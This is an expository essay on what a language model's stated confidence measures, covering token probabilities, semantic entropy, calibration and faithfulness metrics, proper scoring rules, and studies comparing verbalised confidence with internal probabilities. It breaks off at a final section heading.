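# Stated confidence in language models: a report of a probability distribution or a tone of certainty

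## What a model's stated confidence could be reporting

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user asks it a question, they can also ask how sure it is of its answer, and it will reply with something like "90%" or "fairly confident". Researchers call this verbalised confidence, and they collect it largely because they have nothing better. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) that most deployed models do not expose the probabilities they compute, so the stated number is often the only confidence signal available from outside. Whether that number measures anything depends on what is inside the model for it to measure.

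### From token probabilities to a printed answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability, called the token probability, to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*).

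The rest of this section uses an invented example in which a model is asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The right answer is St. Louis, though the Games were first awarded to Chicago. To keep the arithmetic short, each city name counts as one token. For the first token of its answer, the model gives "St. Louis" a probability of 0.5, "It" 0.2, "Chicago" 0.2, and "London" 0.1. After "St. Louis", it has a 0.8 probability of stopping and a 0.2 probability of continuing with ", Missouri". After "It", the continuation "was St. Louis" is practically certain. The complete answer "St. Louis" therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, "St. Louis, Missouri" has 0.1, and "It was St. Louis" has 0.2.

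So far there is no answer, only probabilities. A decoding rule has to pick the tokens. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, written *T*, reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, very high values make them nearly equal, and values near 0 concentrate probability on the most probable token. In the Olympics case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "St. Louis" as the first token from 0.5 to about 0.74, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.37. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes this as replacing the model's distribution with one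 that puts all its mass on a single token.

Greedy decoding would always print "St. Louis" here, so a reader would not see that the model had placed a probability of 0.3 on Chicago and London. A single random draw would show just as little of the distribution. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem and compares ways to fix it: attaching a percentage to the answer, putting the certainty into words, or writing a sentence that lists the other candidates and their probabilities.

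### Ten samples of one question

Asking the question repeatedly shows the alternatives. Suppose ten samples at temperature 1 happen to match the probabilities exactly: "St. Louis" four times, "It was St. Louis" twice, "St. Louis, Missouri" once, "Chicago" twice and "London" once. The samples contain five different strings but only three different answers.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a rule for merging the strings. Two samples belong to the same group if, in the context of the question, each entails the other. A second language model does the judging; against 300 hand-labelled cases theirs was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Applied to the ten samples, the rule yields St. Louis 0.7, Chicago 0.2 and London 0.1. This spread over meanings is the answer distribution, or rather an estimate of it from ten draws. The share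 of samples that give the same answer, 0.7 for St. Louis, is the sampling agreement. Semantic entropy condenses the whole spread into one number:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Here *c* runs over the groups and *P(c)* is the probability of group *c*. The entropy in the example is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without the grouping, the five strings count as five answers and the entropy rises to 1.47. The extra 0.67 comes only from variation in the model's phrasing.

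The same splitting affects the simplest measure, the probability of the printed string. The answer St. Louis has a probability of 0.7, but the string "St. Louis" has only 0.4 because the answer's probability is split among three wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that this can reverse a ranking. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", an unusual wording of the correct answer.

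Length also lowers a string's probability, because each extra token multiplies it by another number below 1. A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which Kim and Kang (2026) use as their token score in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. This removes the length penalty, but the result is no longer the probability of any event, and they caution that it need not be the probability that the answer is correct. The score also depends on the text before the answer, so the same answer to the same question can get a different score under each prompt.

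The answer distribution also depends on how the model is sampled. Sampling the Olympics question at temperature 0.5 would raise the agreement on St. Louis from 0.7 to about 0.85 without changing the model. With only ten draws, an answer with a probability of 0.03 will also be missed about three times in four. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports a finding that counting samples, the usual method, underestimates semantic entropy. Grouping the answers also takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the procedure put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The measure is still useful, but a gap as small as that between a stated 90% and a measured 85% means very little.

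### Three readings of "I am 90% sure"

Suppose a model answers "St. Louis" and adds that it is 90% sure. The number could be a report of its probability distribution over possible answers, a separate evaluation of the answer it gave, or a habit of speech.

If a model's stated confidence is a report, "90%" describes the model's own distribution of answers, meaning that it would give the same answer about nine times in ten if asked repeatedly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want models to express confidence this way. They argue that this is feasible in principle because the statement only has to match the model's internal state, which requires no access to the truth. Their argument leaves a gap, because the distribution is a property of many possible runs and the model that writes "90%" has made only one. To report the distribution,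 some part of the network would have to carry a summary of answers that the model never wrote.

There is some reason to think that a network might estimate where its answer is heading before it finishes writing it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that puts 70% probability on its most probable answer to each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could predict its training text better by shifting probability away from those answers, and to do so from the first token onward it would need some estimate of where its answer was heading. Training should therefore favour networks that form such an estimate. They prove one of the three steps in this argument in full and weaker versions of the other two. Even if the whole argument holds, a model could use the estimate to choose the tokens of its answer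 without using it when it says it is "90% sure".

The report reading predicts that the stated number will rise and fall with sampling agreement from one question to the next. For the Olympics question, the number should have been 70%. Farquhar and colleagues separate arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, from errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. The answer distribution doesn't reveal consistent errors, so a pure report of that distribution would give them all high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues discuss a similar view, which they call a first-order account, in which stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. A string's token probability can differ from the answer distribution, as the Olympics case showed, but this account also predicts high confidence in consistent errors.

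On the evaluation reading, the model answers the request literally. Kim and Kang prompt it for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct", which depends on Olympic history, not on what the model would write on a second attempt. The network produces an answer and then assesses how well it fits the question, drawing at least partly on other information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a second-order account, a term from the neuroscience of decisions. It predicts that a model could detect its own errors, attaching a low number even to an answer it gives every time. The stated number should carry information about correctness that the token probabilities lack, and a mismatch with sampling agreement would then not be a defect.

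According to the habit reading, a model writes "90% sure" only because similar texts tend to continue that way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, where they ask whether a stated confidence matches the model's internal probabilities or is "a separate user-facing behavior". If it is a habit, the numbers should cluster around a few values and shift with the tone of the prompt. They should also stay the same when the answer distribution changes but the question looks the same.

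A habit is hard to rule out because it can track accuracy. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. Obscure questions are harder, so the hedges would correlate with errors and with disagreement among sampled answers, even though the model used neither to produce them. A correlation across a varied set of questions is therefore weak evidence for the report or the evaluation reading. Better tests compare questions that look alike but differ in how consistently the model answers them, or change the network's internal activity directly and measure the effect on the stated number.

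A report of the model's distribution, an evaluation of its answer and a habit can each produce a different number. Suppose a model answers a sports question with "Chicago" ten times out of ten. A report of its distribution would be close to 100%. An evaluation might give 40%, if information about the move to St. Louis was not decisive when the network chose the answer but is available when it evaluates it. A habit would give whatever number usually follows a short answer to a sports question, perhaps 90%, and would give the same number for "St. Louis". Stated confidence could also be a mixture of these. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a "lossy channel", which passes on part of an internal signal and distorts the rest.

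### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Researchers score stated confidence in two ways, against the truth and against the model's own probability distribution. A good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

Calibration concerns the truth. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches 80%, it gets 80% right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into *B* bins by stated confidence (Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the *N* answers:

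$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

A model can have a perfect calibration error of zero even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. That model lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When AUROC is middling, withholding doubtful answers to reduce errors also discards many correct ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way meant discarding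 52% of the correct answers.

Faithfulness leaves the truth out. It is the match between what a model states and its own answer distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) scores it as 1 minus the average gap between the two, taken over the *L* statements in a response:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\,\text{stated}_l - \text{intrinsic}_l\,\right|$$

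The intrinsic term is the model's own confidence in the statement. Agreement among sampled answers can serve as a proxy for it. To extend the score to prose, *MetaFaith* (2025) replaces the stated number with a rating of how decisive each claim sounds. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the birth year counts as the less decisive claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean a fit with correctness, which is nearly the opposite of the sense used here.

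Three hypothetical models that differ only in their stated confidence show how the scores can diverge. All three give the same answers to 100 questions, with 95% sampling agreement on each question. They get 40 of the 50 easier questions right and 20 of the 50 harder ones.

| Model | States on easier questions | States on harder questions | ECE | AUROC | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated, unfaithful | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
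| B: faithful, miscalibrated | 95% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C: calibrated, uninformative | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Model B's stated confidence matches its sampling agreement perfectly, but would mislead anyone who took its 95% as the chance of being right. Of the three models, only model A produces numbers that help a user decide which answers to check, even though they don't match its sampling agreement. The evaluation reading predicts model A's pattern, and the report reading predicts model B's. But model B might just as well have a habit of saying 95%. Its perfect score can't distinguish these explanations, because its sampling agreement never varies.

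Stated confidence can be both faithful and calibrated only if the answer distribution is itself calibrated, so that answers with 70% agreement are right 70% of the time. This depends partly on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model purely to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, which gives the instruction-tuned model that people chat with. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' answer distributions were well calibrated when the models replied in a word or a sentence, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward) systematically broke this calibration. In a base model, then, a number that tracks the answer distribution also tracks accuracy, so the report and evaluation readings predict similar figures. Instruction-tuned models offer a better test because the two readings predict different figures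 for them.

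## What a stated probability, and a claim of certainty, would commit a model to

No single outcome can show that "75% sure" was wrong, because the speaker expected to be right but allowed for being wrong. Stating the number is a commitment only if the speaker is penalized for a bad one. Statisticians have worked out which penalties give speakers a reason to state the probability they actually believe.

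### Why honesty minimises the penalty

A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster based on the probability they stated and what then happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Some natural-looking rules can be exploited. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Skylar, who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She receives a payment equal to the probability she gave to the weather that arrives. If she reports her beliefs honestly, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average, but if she claims to be 100% sure of sun, she earns an average of 0.70.

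A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true belief, and nothing else, minimises the expected penalty. Brier's rule charges the squared distance between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*:

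$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster cannot change it by reporting a different probability. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

The logarithmic score charges minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The expected penalty is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

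Its slope in *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is negative below *p*, zero at *p* and positive above it. Honesty is again the cheapest policy. For a forecaster who believes 0.75, the two rules give these expected penalties:

| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.56 + 0.13 = 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.2100 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.2451 | 1.16 |
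| 1.00 | 0.2500 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 75% has the same expected penalty for claiming certainty as for saying 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for claiming certainty is infinite, because one time in four the forecaster will have given a probability of 0 to what happened. It is infinite for any belief below 100%, even for someone who believes 99.9%, though under the Brier score that person's expected penalty is only a millionth higher than if they had stated 99.9%.

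Both derivations assume that the forecaster has a belief *p* and tries to reduce the penalty on *q*. Neither assumption automatically holds for a language model. Waghmare and Ziegel note that minimising the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, so ordinary training does use that score, but it applies it to the model's probabilities for the next token. When a training text contains "I am 90% sure", the model's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to "90", whether or not the writer turned out to be right. A false "90%" in the model's own answers carries no penalty unless developers add one in later training.

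### A flat answer is a weaker claim than "100%"

Suppose a quiz awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The best policy is to give the most probable answer, whether its probability is 0.99 or just 0.1 with many rivals. An answer of "St. Louis" with no stated confidence therefore commits a model only to the claim that no other city is more likely. The answer alone doesn't imply certainty, though readers may hear it that way.

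Taken literally, "I am 100% sure" commits the speaker to accept a bet on St. Louis at any odds. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, also connect the strength of a belief with how hard it is to give up in the light of new evidence, and under Bayes' rule a belief with probability 1 can't be given up at all. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each answer by how well that answer predicts the evidence, then rescales, so if Chicago starts at 0, it stays at 0 whatever document turns up.

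*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models given evidence along with a question expressed high confidence when the evidence fitted the question and low confidence when it was irrelevant. Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1, so if a model says "100%" and then drops to 60% after reading irrelevant evidence, either it is not updating by Bayes' rule or its "100%" never meant a probability of 1. The second explanation is more charitable, since people round too, and rounding 0.97 up to 1 adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier penalty. A fair reading of "100%" might be "above 99%", which is still a demanding claim because it means fewer than about ten in a thousand such answers should be wrong.

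### What one number leaves open

A probability of 75% on St. Louis commits the speaker to 25% on everything else, but doesn't specify how that 25% is divided. Chicago could have all of it, or fifty cities could have 0.5% each. The entropy is 0.56 nats with one rival and 1.54 nats with fifty. A user who knew that Chicago was the only rival could settle the matter with one search, whereas fifty equally likely rivals would leave no shortlist to check.

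*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) defines a precise forecaster as one whose belief is a probability distribution over all the outcomes. In forecasting theory, a strictly proper scoring rule rewards such a forecaster for stating the whole distribution. Scoring only whether "St. Louis" was right elicits just the probability of that answer. An evaluator would have to ask for the other probabilities, and tests of self-description address whether models can supply them.

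A spread of probabilities can also reflect either chance in the world or the answerer's doubt. Someone who knows that a die is fair has no doubts about the die, but still gives each face one chance in six because the roll is random. The 1904 Games have already had their host, so a probability of 0.7 on St. Louis describes only the answerer's doubt. Hofweber and colleagues likewise distinguish believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France from believing, as almost nobody does, that there is a 99% *chance* that Paris is in France.

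Sampling agreement mixes these kinds of spread with a third, which arises when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a prime number below 20 could spread its answers evenly over all eight primes. Its sampling agreement would be 12.5%, even though each answer would deserve full confidence. Reporting "12.5% sure" would accurately describe the distribution of answers but would not give the user any useful information. A low agreement score is a sign of doubt only when the question has one right answer.

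### Four states behind "I am certain"

Suppose a model answers "St. Louis" and adds that it is certain. Its answer distribution might put nearly all its probability on St. Louis, or it might be broad, with decoding printing only the most likely answer. The stated confidence is also generated text, so decoding can hide its spread too. If a model gives "100%" a probability of 0.4, "80%" 0.35 and "60%" 0.25, greedy decoding prints "100%" every time, although the average of the three is 83%. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that no single stated confidence can directly reveal what a model believes, because sampling is random and could have produced a different number.

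A model's answers can also vary while its separate evaluation of them is certain. It could answer "Chicago" by mistake in a few samples and still, when shown both names, rate St. Louis near 100% and Chicago near 0. The model may also be stating the number out of habit, as it would for almost any short factual answer.

An experimenter can largely separate these with two simple observations. The experimenter samples many answers to the question at temperature 1, then shows the model each answer in a fresh conversation and asks how likely it is to be right. If every sample gives the same answer, the experimenter supplies a plausible rival.

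| Behind the claim | Fresh samples | Ratings of the separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distribution concentrated on one answer | Nearly always St. Louis | Near 100% for St. Louis, near 0 for the supplied rival |
| Broad distribution, decoding printed the peak | Several cities | Middling, in line with how often each appears |
| Certain evaluation, varying samples | Several cities | Near 100% for one, near 0 for the others |
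| Habit | Either pattern | High for every city, rivals included |

The ratings in the bottom row break the rules of probability. Only one city hosted the Games, so the probabilities can total at most 100%, but three cities at 95% each total 285%. Similar incoherence seems to be common. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that models cannot report their credence in a claim in a way that satisfies basic axioms of probability. A total above 100% doesn't prove that the ratings come from habit, because a noisy evaluation, or a tendency to agree with whatever answer the prompt contains, could also produce it.

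A model could also pass the sampling test through a subtler habit of matching its confidence to the difficulty of the question. To address this, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) borrow a test from neuroscience in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They showed models pairs of visual options, such as two patches that differ in contrast, and controlled how strongly each image favoured the right response. At each strength, they varied irrelevant details that made some images harder for the model than others. Their confidence signal was the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. Token probabilities are computed from these scores.

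If the gap between a model's answer scores reflects the evidence behind its choice, the gap should rise with stimulus strength on correct trials and fall on errors. An error on an easy image happens only when the internal evidence slightly favors the wrong answer, so the gap should be small. A signal that followed only how easy the image looked would rise on both. In the contrast task, the slope of Qwen 2.5 7B's score gap against stimulus strength was +8.08 on correct trials and −1.11 on errors. Three other models also showed the expected patterns in simple tasks. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. So at least in simple decisions, these models compute something that an honest probability could be based on. However, the experiment measured answer scores, and a printed percentage might not depend on them. The same test would work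 on printed percentages.

### How a reasoning trace hides spread

Many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace often determines the answer, so the answer's token probability measures only the uncertainty that remains after the trace.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. Six traces in ten lead to A and four lead to B, and at the end of every trace the model gives its chosen answer a token probability of 0.99. Whichever trace a user happens to see, the answer looks certain. The probability of A before any trace exists is a sum over all the traces *r* that the model could write for the question *x*:

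$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(A\mid r,x)$$

The probability of A is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, and the probability of B is 0.402. The uncertainty now comes from which trace the model produces rather than from the last token.

The 0.99 correctly describes what comes next, given the text so far. A percentage written after the trace has the same ambiguity, since "99% sure" may mean the probability given this argument or the probability over all the arguments the model could have produced. Which one a user should prefer depends on how good the trace is. If it contains a valid proof, it should raise the user's confidence. But if traces leading to A are right only 60% of the time, reading one makes the answer seem settled without giving the user any more reason to believe it.

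Experiments with models that take images as well as text suggest that a model can easily come to appear certain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered 200 visual mathematics questions, then reasoned and answered again with everything it had written still in view. The first answers carried real uncertainty. After one round of conditioning on the earlier reasoning trace and answer, the probability of the repeated answer rose almost to 1. On a different set of questions, wrong answers also received higher probabilities when the trace mentioned them more often. The effect occurs even when the answer does not appear word for word in the trace, as long as the reasoning converges on it.

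The trace may also prevent the model from forming a good answer distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models become calibrated when they can easily predict, before writing anything, how likely they are to give each answer. That is plausible for a one-word reply, but the answer is hard to foresee when the model can solve a problem only by working through it. As expected from their account, they found that reasoning traces broke calibration even in base models.

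An experimenter has to sample complete traces and compare their final answers to see the spread. Ten traces give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of an answer is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten traces and 0.05 with a hundred.

### Does predicting text teach a model how reliable it is?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model's stated confidence cannot mean much. A model learns from text, and its statement of confidence is more text, so it has learned how people talk when they are sure but not how often such people turn out to be right. Calibration would have to come from outside, for example by adjusting the numbers against a set of questions with known answers. This is a position paper that argues for handing quantitative decisions to another class of model, and all three authors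 have ties to the company Duo Dimensio. The argument is still serious, because it follows from how the training penalty works.

One reply is that a model may need to track how reliable claims are in order to predict expressions of confidence. Suppose half the claims in a text are well established and half are shaky. Writers attach "certainly" to 60% of the established claims and 20% of the shaky ones, and "probably" to the rest. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart does best by always giving "certainly" a probability of 0.4, for an average logarithmic penalty of 0.67 per word. A model that can tell them apart can reduce the average penalty to 0.59. Training therefore favours learning which claims are shaky, but only to the extent that writers' choice of words depends on it.

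But this model learns how reliable the writers' claims are, not how reliable its own are. Historians may write about a medieval treaty with complete and justified confidence, and a model that saw the treaty mentioned twice could predict their tone correctly and still get the date wrong. I think the most damaging version of the objection is that a confident tone can be accurate for the people who wrote the text but inaccurate for the model that imitates them.

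Nakkiran and colleagues expect training to favour an internal estimate about the model's own answers, but their argument doesn't extend to the percentage the model prints. Stated confidence is a reliable self-report only if it depends on that internal estimate.

None of this shows that a model's stated confidence cannot draw on internal information. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. The inference fails because models are also trained later with other goals, and because a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether their stated confidence does draw on such information.

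### Whether a model has credences at all

Scoring rules compare a stated probability *q* with a believed probability *p*. Philosophers call *p* a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, and they disagree about whether language models have credences.

Keeling and Street conclude that researchers who say a model is 75% confident mean it literally. The phrase can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because the propositions in question are about film directors and capital cities, not about which word comes next. Nor is it just a label for useful numbers, since many of these researchers want honest models and explicitly worry that a model could imitate a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has an actual level of confidence that the imitation could misstate.

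They find the evidence inconclusive on whether such credences exist. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because training on human language would lead it to produce them whether or not it had credences. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity, provide better evidence. They can predict whether a statement is true more often than chance. But information about truth need not be a belief, let alone a belief with a particular strength.

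Keeling and Street's third claim, the most important for measurement, is that the usual methods may fail to detect credences even if they exist. Sampling depends on temperature and on rules that discard improbable tokens. An experimenter can remove those distortions by sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution, but Keeling and Street say there is still no explanation of why the resulting frequencies should match a credence. Token probabilities raise another difficulty because they attach to words, whereas credences attach to propositions.

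Hofweber and colleagues offer a way across. Ask the model whether *p* is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and of all the ways to dissent, and take the ratio:

$$cr(p)=\frac{\text{assent}(p)}{\text{assent}(p)+\text{dissent}(p)}$$

If assent has a probability of 0.6 and dissent 0.2, the credence is 0.75, because the calculation leaves out the remaining 0.2, the probability of replies that do neither. Keeling and Street reject a formula of this type because some of those replies, such as "probably" or "unsure", also express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

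Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude phrases such as "I am certain" when determining a model's credence. On their view, a model should say "I am certain that *p*" only if its credence in *p* is very high, and a mismatch arguably breaks a norm of coherence. They have good reason for the exclusion, because a claim of certainty that helped determine the credence would be checked partly against itself. The exclusion does not answer Keeling and Street's other objection, that rewording the question changes the token probabilities and so the credence. A belief about the 1904 Olympics should not depend on whether the question begins "Did" or "Is it true that".

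The formula also allows incoherent credences, such as 0.7 that St. Louis was the host and 0.5 that it was not. Hofweber and colleagues count this as a failure of rationality, and use a result by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why. The Brier penalties for the two credences total 0.34 if St. Louis was the host and 0.74 if it wasn't. Moving to the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 lowers these totals to 0.32 and 0.72. Since the penalty is lower in both cases, anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to prefer the coherent pair.

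Not every model aims at accuracy in their sense. They hold that a belief is correct if it is true, whereas the internal states of a model trained only on text are correct if they fit the text. Such a model might carry information about the world without believing any of it, as tracks in snow carry information about wildlife. Further training that rewards truthfulness could turn some of these states into beliefs. On this view, base models generally have no beliefs, yet their answer distributions are often better calibrated than those of instruction-tuned models, which may have beliefs. So whether a number is useful does not settle whether it expresses a credence.

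Other philosophers use different criteria for belief. Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever argue that models must have beliefs because they answer questions, and answering presupposes beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require more. They count an internal state as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is coherent with other such states, can be read in the same way across topics, and guides the model's output. Existing probes have not met this standard; when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on the negations of the statements used to train them, the probes did worse than chance.

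Shanahan (2024) ties the concept of belief to behaviour in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. Economists have long held a version of this view, in which an agent's credences are the probabilities that best explain its choices. On this view, a claim of certainty commits a model to particular choices. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses ten and declining to answer scores zero. Answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds 10/11, about 91%. If a model is trying to score well, it contradicts itself by saying it is 100% sure the answer is St. Louis and then declining to answer.

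## Comparing the stated number with token probabilities

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can test whether its stated confidence reports a probability distribution by asking a few hundred questions and correlating those probabilities with the stated numbers. Multiple-choice questions give the cleanest test. When the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning before it, the answer's probability isn't split among different wordings, so the token probability of "B" is close to the share of samples that would answer "B" at temperature 1.

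### Thirty models and ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of their ten tasks involved classification, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or answering a general-knowledge question, with at most 200 questions per task. In a single reply, the model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the option tokens so they added up to 1 and took the chosen option's share as the model's internal confidence.

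The main measure was the Pearson correlation *r*, which is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It averaged 0.135 across individual questions. At that value, token probability accounts for about 2% of the variation in stated confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also averaged each score for every combination of model, task and prompt. Across all combinations, the correlation between these averages rose to *r* = 0.48. However, instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on both measures, and pooling two such groups produces an upward trend even if neither group has one. The correlation was 0.26 within the base models and about zero within the instruction-tuned models.

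It would be easy to conclude from the zero that instruction tuning cuts the link between the two numbers. The per-question results don't support that:

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between means | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Average correlation per question | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

On individual questions, the instruction-tuned models did slightly better, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Their calibration was clearly worse. Training may raise stated confidence without weakening its connection to token probability, and the two effects need separate explanations.

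The correlations behind the 0.135 average also vary widely. With one prompt, Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.82 on a task about the meaning of unusual word combinations and −0.09 on a task about cause and effect. With another prompt, the correlation on the word-combination task fell to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correlation tends to be higher on easier tasks, but the trend across all eight tasks was too uncertain to rule out the opposite. It became statistically significant only when they left out a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, on which the models did badly but the two scores were still correlated.

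For the other two tasks, the models wrote free-text answers, and Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy over five samples. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions and from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage in a running conversation. The trivia results are the best evidence in the study that stated confidence tracks the answer distribution, but trivia is also the task where a habit of hedging on obscure questions could most easily produce the same pattern.

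### How bunching weakens a correlation

In instruction-tuned models, the token probability of the chosen option is often close to 1, and the stated number is often 8, 9 or 10. Because both measures cluster near the top of their scales, the correlation between them is lower.

Suppose a model's stated confidence follows the order of its token probabilities perfectly, but it uses only two numbers. It writes 10 for the fraction *q* of questions with the highest token probabilities and 9 for all the others. If the token probabilities are evenly spread, the correlation is

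$$r=\sqrt{3\,q(1-q)}$$

The correlation is 0.87 if the model writes 10 for half the questions, 0.69 if it does so for one in five, and 0.24 for one in fifty. If it always writes 9, the correlation is undefined because the stated number doesn't vary.

Bunched token probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose now that the stated number equals the token probability plus some unrelated noise. If σ*ₚ* is the standard deviation of the token probabilities and σ*ₙ* that of the noise, then

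$$r=\frac{\sigma_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_n^2}}$$

With noise of 0.1 and token probabilities that vary by 0.2, the correlation is 0.89. If the token probabilities vary by only 0.02 because nearly all of them are close to 1, the correlation drops to 0.20, even though the model forms its stated number in the same way.

When token probabilities barely vary, the questions are a poor test, and we can learn little about the model from the weak correlation. But when the probabilities vary and the model still writes 9 every time, the stated number has failed as a report of them.

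Zhang and colleagues found signs of both. In a regression over 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, a wider spread of stated numbers went with a higher correlation, and the spread and average of the two scores generally mattered more than the model's family or version. Consistent with this, the average correlation fell from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 to 0.22 in Qwen3, and in the 14-billion-parameter base models the standard deviation of the stated numbers fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points. But a wider spread also went with a larger average distance between stated confidence and token probability, because the two can differ by more when a model uses the whole scale.

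### The digits have probabilities of their own

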